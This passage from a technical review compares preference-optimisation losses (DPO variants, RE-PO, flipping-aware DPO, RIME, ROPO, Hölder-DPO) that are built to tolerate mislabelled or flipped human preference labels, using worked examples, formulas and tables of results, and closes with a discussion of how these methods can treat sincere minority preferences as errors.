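Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, compared several of these losses after reversing a fixed share of the training labels, from 0% to 30%. They trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which labellers had marked the safer answer, and tested on unaltered prompts. The table gives the win rates judged by GPT-4.1 mini and the percentage of attacks that got an answer rated unsafe by a separate classifier, MD-Judge.

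| Method | Win rate at 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Successful attacks at 0% flips | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
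| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

At each flip rate, the win rates of the first four methods are within three percentage points of one another. Between 0% and 30% flips, plain DPO lost 2.4 points, conservative DPO 2.6 and robust DPO 3.6, so the win rates do not support Liu and colleagues' claim that conservative and robust DPO slow the decline caused by flips. The attack results favour robust DPO, whose rate rose by 7.9 points, compared with 11.9 for plain DPO.

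CompassDPO and Dr.DPO did much better than the other four methods, but they already did so before the researchers reversed any labels. Dr.DPO trains against a pessimistic version of the data to guard against outliers. CompassDPO partly reverses the loss on a few pairs that strongly contradict the model, and reduces the influence of the pairs with the highest losses in each batch. Reducing their influence helped more on its own than the partial reversals did. The mixture would have been a natural addition to this comparison because it also reduces the influence of high-loss labels.

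The choice of loss mattered more for larger models, even with no added flips. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the win rate was 82.1% with robust DPO, 69.2% with plain DPO and 59.5% with conservative DPO. For Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the win rates were 82.7%, 75.8% and 67.7%. The losses ranked in the same order in the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues on Anthropic's data. This order fits the explanation that these models benefited from a harder push towards the preferred answers, but errors already in the dataset could also produce it.

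### Mislabelling, uncertainty and short training

The population gaps compared above describe where training would end with unlimited labels and steps, but language model training usually stops much earlier. Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, therefore analyse models after a finite number of steps. They derive guarantees for how well a model will judge new pairs, depending on the noise rate, the number of samples and the distribution of the preference data. They analyse DPO, IPO and related losses, and test their predictions on language models.

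Im and Li treat mislabelling and uncertainty as different kinds of noise. This is similar to the distinction between a flipped label on an obvious pair and a real disagreement about a close one. Experiments that randomly reverse labels test only robustness to mislabelling, so a loss that does well in them may still be a poor choice for a dataset in which most disagreement comes from close pairs.

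## 2024 to 2026: estimating error rates and finding wrong labels

The mixture and the unbiased loss both need an error rate, which developers usually guess or choose by trying several values. Since 2024, researchers have tried to estimate the rate from the labels, and some have also judged each label separately. Both approaches start from the probability that a particular label is wrong, given what the reward model has learned from the other labels.

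### Expectation-maximisation on twenty labels

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is whether the labeller was paying attention. EM starts with rough values for the rewards and the random-response rate λ, then repeats three steps:

1. For each label, compute the probability that it was random, r = (λ/2) / [(1 − λ)σ(Δ) + λ/2].
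2. Refit the rewards with the plain logistic loss, giving each label a weight of 1 − r.
3. Set λ to the average of r over all labels.

The weight 1 − r also appears as a factor in the gradient of the mixture loss. EM adds the third step.

This example returns to the BeamRider contractors, with one unknown reward, d, for shooting a ship. In ten comparisons the clips differ by one ship shot, and the contractors chose the clip with more in seven. In another ten the clips differ by four, and they chose the clip with more in nine. Minimising the plain logistic loss gives d = 0.59. From this value, with λ = 0.10, the first step gives these probabilities.

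| Clip preferred | Number of labels | Reward gap Δ | Probability that each label is random | Expected number of random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more ship | 7 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| One fewer | 3 | −0.59 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Four more | 9 | 2.36 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Four fewer | 1 | −2.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Refitting with the new weights raises d to 0.71, because the one dissenting four-ship label now counts for less. The expected number of random labels is 1.87 out of 20, so λ becomes 0.093. With the larger d, the probability that the dissenting label is random rises to 0.48 in the second round. The values converge slowly to d = 1.06 and λ = 0.18, where the model predicts exactly the observed 70% and 90%.

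Twenty labels are far too few to make this estimate reliable. The estimate of λ would have been zero if all ten four-ship labels had favoured more ships, and 0.40 if two of them had favoured fewer ships.

### What makes the rate estimable

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *RE-PO* that EM can recover a labeller's true flip rate if the model already gives the correct probabilities for an attentive labeller's choices. It cannot do so if attentive labellers would be evenly split on every pair. If p is the probability that an attentive labeller gives a certain label, the curvature of the likelihood contains the factor (2p − 1)², which is zero at p = 0.5. At that value, flipping labels doesn't change their probabilities, so such pairs carry no information about the flip rate.

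Easy pairs, those with large reward gaps, give the most information about the flip rate. Suppose a developer knows the reward gaps and wants to estimate a flip rate of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point. This takes about 475 labels on pairs with a gap of 10, but about 9,700 on pairs with a gap of 1. If the gaps are unknown, they are hard to estimate separately from the flip rate because either can explain the same errors. The same problem arises with slope and lapse rate in psychophysics.

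Several labels on the same pairs help in estimating error rates, especially if they come from at least three people. Suppose three labellers make independent errors on easy pairs, and let a, b and c be their values of 1 − 2ε, where ε is each person's flip rate. The first two agree with probability (1 + ab)/2, and similarly for the other pairs of labellers, so the three agreement rates give ab, ac and bc. Then a² = (ab)(ac)/(bc), and b and c can be found the same way. Agreement rates of 93.2%, 83.6% and 81.5% give flip rates of 2%, 5% and 15%. With two labellers, the developer learns only the product ab and cannot tell which of them makes more errors.

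A flexible network can make the estimate of λ too low by memorising wrong labels. If it predicts every label, right or wrong, with a large positive gap, then every label has r = (λ/2)/(1 − λ/2). An initial λ of 0.10 falls to 0.053 after one round and 0.027 after two, and keeps roughly halving, however many labels are wrong. Estimating λ from labels that the network has not trained on avoids this, but a poor reward model then makes the estimate too high, because EM counts the model's mistakes as labelling errors.

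### A reliability for each labeller

Cao and colleagues' method, RE-PO, gives each labeller k a reliability η_k, equal to one minus the labeller's flip rate. It builds on a 1979 technique by Dawid and Skene for estimating observers' error rates. RE-PO computes the probability w that a label is correct, then trains the language model with weight w on the label as given and 1 − w on the reversed label. After each batch, it moves η_k a tenth of the way towards the average w of that labeller's labels.

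With DPO's logistic loss, the gradient weight of a label is

wσ(−Δ) − (1 − w)σ(Δ) = w − σ(Δ).

Substituting the formula for w turns this into the gradient weight of the mixture likelihood with ε = 1 − η_k. RE-DPO, the DPO version of RE-PO, is therefore the mixture loss with estimated error rates, so its results are evidence about that loss.

The main experiments used two instruction-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The data did not identify labellers, so Cao and colleagues fitted a single reliability for all of them. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer.

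| Loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| RE-DPO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

The gain for Mistral depends heavily on the settings, and the researchers used the best combination in the main comparison. With other starting reliabilities, RE-DPO scored between 30.9% and 31.4%, and with other update speeds, between 30.1% and 33.4%. All these scores beat plain DPO, but most of the seven-point gain disappears. RE-PO also improved most of the other losses they tried, though label smoothing did better for one loss on each model.

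Cao and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human labellers. RE-DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Most labellers' estimated reliabilities were close to 1, but some were much lower. They compared RE-DPO only with plain DPO, so the results do not show whether 227 separate rates worked better than one.

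The researchers also checked the estimates by adding known flips to copies of a dataset, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, including when one of two simulated labellers became steadily worse.

### A flip probability for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that the chance of an error should depend on what the labeller is reading. Their flipping-aware DPO uses the mixture likelihood with a separate flip probability for each pair,

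ε_x = σ(ω·h + ω₀),

where h is a list of features and the weights ω and ω₀ come from training. The features are the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the language model, and of their implicit rewards. The differences are absolute values, so ε_x is the same whichever answer the labeller chose. The method can therefore learn that people make more mistakes on long answers, but it cannot represent a habit of choosing the longer one.

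Training starts with a warm-up that fits the flip model using what the language model has learned early in training. It then alternates between updating the flip model and the language model. If the flip probability ε_x rises above one half, the gradient changes sign and the language model learns the reverse of the label.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues generated flip probabilities from pair features and reversed every label with a flip probability above 0.8. This reverses all the labels in some regions of the data, leaving no correct ones there to offset the errors. Flipping-aware DPO used only the length features in these tests. The table gives the percentage of clean test pairs that Pythia 1B ranked correctly and its win rate against the same model before preference training. Golden HH is a version of Anthropic's preference dataset in which GPT-4 answers replace poor ones.

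| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy, no added flips | UltraFeedback accuracy, 40% flips | Golden HH accuracy, 40% flips | Golden HH win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 53.9% | 60.9% | 49.1% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 47.7% | 56.8% | 54.1% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 54.1% | 62.0% | 49.2% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

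The test favours flipping-aware DPO, because a logistic model of pair features generated the flips and the method fits the same kind of model. Without added flips, its win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9%, against 67.0% for plain DPO. The comparison also omits the mixture model with a single constant error rate, which would have shown how much the features contribute.

On Golden HH with 20% flips, accuracy was between 77% and 85% without the warm-up and between 97% and 99% with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the flip model needs enough training before it can guide the language model.

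### Removing labels: RIME and ROPO

*RIME* assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped, then tries to identify the flipped ones by their loss. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, where ρ is small, the model gives each correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A flipped label then gets a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), or roughly ρ, so its loss is at least about −log ρ.

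RIME turns this into a threshold of −log ρ + αρ, where α is at most 0.5 and ρ is the highest loss among the labels it kept in the previous update. With ρ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 2.35. A label's loss reaches this threshold when the model's reward for the rejected option is about 2.25 higher than for the preferred one. RIME also raises the threshold when the losses vary widely, by an amount that shrinks during training. It keeps labels whose loss is below the threshold, reverses those above a second, higher threshold, and discards the rest.

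During its warm start, RIME trains the reward model to predict an exploration bonus, which is larger for situations unlike those the agent has seen. This prevents a sudden loss of the agent's earlier learning when the preference labels arrive, though it does not teach the model what people want. The tests used scripted labels with random flips on six simulated robot tasks, and the paper reports that RIME clearly outperformed earlier methods.

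Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also assume a constant flip rate in *ROPO*. They give each label a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to the number of labels they want to keep. They prove that the best solution gives a weight of 1 to the labels with the lowest losses and 0 to the others. ROPO therefore alternates between training the language model and dropping a fixed share of the labels with the highest losses. It also generates new answers to compensate for information lost with the discarded pairs.

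The logistic loss separates clean and flipped labels poorly on close pairs. For example, Liang and colleagues consider two pairs with 60% agreement among attentive labellers and a flip rate of 30%. The model's predicted probabilities must be within four percentage points of their final values before a low loss reliably identifies the clean label. They therefore changed the gradient weight to

[4α / (1 + α)²] · σ(−Δ) · [1 + ασ(Δ)],

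with α of at least 1. When α is above 1, the weight falls once a label contradicts the model strongly enough, but it levels off at 4α/(1 + α)² instead of approaching zero. With α = 6, the most suspicious label still has a weight of 0.49. Removing such labels is left to the filter.

Liang and colleagues report that ROPO's win rate fell by no more than 4% when they randomly flipped 40% of the labels. In the test by Xu and colleagues, where the flips depended on features of the data, ROPO's accuracy on Golden HH fell from 98.8% to 62.0%. Filtering by loss works when most labels among similar pairs are correct, and fails when the labels are wrong across a whole group of similar pairs.

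### Hölder-DPO and the pull of outliers

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, look for a redescending loss, one in which a label's influence vanishes as the label contradicts the model more strongly. They prove that IPO, Dr.DPO and the plain, conservative and robust versions of DPO lack this property, and describe their own Hölder-DPO as the first DPO variant to have it. They do not examine the mixture likelihood, whose gradient weight also approaches zero for labels that strongly contradict the model.

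Hölder-DPO has a setting γ, which is 2 by default. The loss for one label is then

L = −3σ(Δ)² + 2σ(Δ)³,

and its gradient weight is 6σ(Δ)²σ(−Δ)². The table compares the weights. Only the pattern within each row matters, since a different learning rate could rescale a row.

| Loss | Δ = −10 | Δ = −3 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.10 | 0.0008 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
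| ROPO, α = 6 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

The Hölder weights are symmetric, so a label that contradicts the model by 3 has the same weight as one that agrees by 3. For any gap, the losses for the two possible labels on a pair add up to −1. Random flips at a constant rate below one half therefore shrink all differences in the average loss by the same factor and don't change which reward model is best. Unlike the mixture, however, this loss cannot recover the size of a gap. Whenever most labels favour an answer, even if only 60% do, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so only early stopping or some other limit keeps the gap finite.

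Fujisawa and colleagues also estimate the share of wrong labels after training. Their formula measures how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over the observed labels. If a share ε of labels has a probability near zero and all the others have equal probabilities, it gives ε. But close pairs also affect the estimate. Suppose no labels are wrong, and the model correctly gives half of them a probability of 1 and the other half 0.5. With γ = 2, the formula still estimates that 17% are wrong.

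On the film-review task that Chowdhury and colleagues had used, with labels flipped artificially, the method's estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% but too low above that. When the true rate was 40%, the estimate was 24%, and 93% of the labels that the method identified as flipped really were. On multilingual conversations with 40% flips, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a win rate of 63.1% with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr.DPO and 58.0% with plain DPO. Cao and colleagues found less benefit on data without added flips. On AlpacaEval 2, Hölder-DPO scored 30.1% for Mistral, slightly above plain DPO, and 39.3% for Llama, slightly below it.

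On Anthropic's original dataset, Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong. Removing the suspected labels improved every method tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. Ambiguous pairs and real disagreements also raise the estimate, so the 25% does not measure careless answers alone.

### Errors that follow features of the behaviour

Labellers may make more mistakes when two clips look alike or when a detail is hard to see. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME against such errors on three simulated walking and running tasks. A program gave the correct label for each pair, and the researchers reversed 10% to 40% of the labels according to different rules.

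"Magnitude" errors depend on how much the force that the robot applies at its joints differs between the two clips. "Margin" errors reverse the labels on the pairs that the current reward model scores as most nearly equal. "Distance hybrid" errors are more likely for pairs that the model scores as similar and whose clips also look similar. The table gives RIME's average final return over five runs.

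| Errors | Walker, 10% | 30% | HalfCheetah, 10% | 30% | Quadruped, 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Magnitude | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Margin | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Distance hybrid | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |

The results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations often above 100. Some feature-dependent errors did less harm than constant ones, especially on Walker. But on HalfCheetah with 40% errors, the return was 309 with a constant rate, 2 with margin errors and almost zero with distance hybrid errors.

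RIME misses margin errors because of its threshold. A label on a pair with equal predicted rewards has a loss of 0.69, whether right or wrong, and RIME discards only labels with much higher losses. The mixture would miss these errors too, because it gives such a label nearly the same weight as the plain loss does. A constant error rate cannot represent them either. With any λ below 1, it implies that the better clip wins more than half of the labels on every pair, but margin errors make the worse clip win consistently on the closest pairs.

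These margin errors are more severe than ordinary human uncertainty. People who cannot tell two clips apart will choose correctly about half the time, and the softmax already allows for that. The test shows what happens when labellers are reliably wrong about close pairs, which would require some systematic misunderstanding.

Li and colleagues also tested three methods that do not look for wrong labels. On HalfCheetah, RIME was not the best method in 94% of the conditions. RUNE, which rewards the agent for exploring where the reward model is uncertain, was usually the most stable. SURF often did worst, possibly because it uses the reward model to label additional pairs, which multiplies the model's errors.

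The researchers then used vision-language models to label pairs of images. On a pole-balancing task, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the wrong label 46% of the time, yet the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. Most of the model's wrong labels were for pairs of similar images, where a mistake does little damage to the learned reward. An error rate is therefore a poor guide to harm unless the developer also knows which pairs are mislabelled.

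### The case for a single constant

The constant term has one parameter and requires no threshold or decision about any individual label. A label that loses its influence can regain it if the reward model changes. RIME can permanently skew its own training by reversing correct labels. A flip model with many features can treat a real preference as a local run of errors, which a single rate is too inflexible to do. RE-PO's sensitivity to its settings suggests that even one rate can be hard to estimate reliably during training.

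*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits the formula to a 1988 statistics paper by Copas and includes it in a comparison of methods under random flips, feature-dependent flips and flips on clear-cut pairs. The paper's own method generalises the formula by giving each label a separate weight in place of 1 − ε. In the simulations, each method is scored by the angle between the true and fitted preference directions. The direction determines the rankings, but the angle does not measure errors in the scale of the reward gaps, where much of the distortion from a constant error rate occurs.

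### Minority preferences treated as errors

All of these methods define an error as a label that disagrees with what the model has learned from other labellers, so a labeller who sincerely holds a minority view can look the same as a careless one. If 20% of labellers prefer a different answer, the plain loss fits a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of the majority's answer, and the size of that gap reflects the disagreement. If the developer treats those labels as errors by assuming a 20% flip rate, the best-fitting gap is infinite and no longer reflects how many labellers disagreed.

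Estimating a reliability for each labeller can spread this effect to other questions. Suppose a labeller disagrees with the majority on 30% of clear-cut pairs and RE-PO assigns them a reliability of 0.7. On a pair that the model scores as equal, their label has a gradient weight of 0.20, compared with 0.45 for a labeller with a reliability of 0.95. They have less than half the influence of the other labeller, even on topics where nobody disputes their judgment.

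Cao and colleagues describe the low-reliability labellers in MultiPref as noisy, but they do not report checking whether these labellers were careless or had different values. Two examples from another of their datasets look like mistakes. In one, the prompt asked for a single category number, and the answer labelled as better continued with a long series of unrelated problems. Many pairs that Hölder-DPO removed from Anthropic's data are harder to classify, because they involve harmful requests where both answers provide information, and labellers may reasonably disagree about which is worse.

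Better benchmark scores are inconclusive because most of these studies use a language model as the judge, and a judge that shares the majority's standards will score a system higher for ignoring the minority.

The constant term carries the same risk, since it also reduces the weight of labels that strongly contradict the model. But it applies the same rule to everyone, and a person's answers on one topic do not lower their influence on another.

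Asking the same people to label some easy pairs twice would help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who answers 10% of comparisons at random will contradict themselves on 9.5% of these pairs, while someone with a firm minority view will give the same answer both times.
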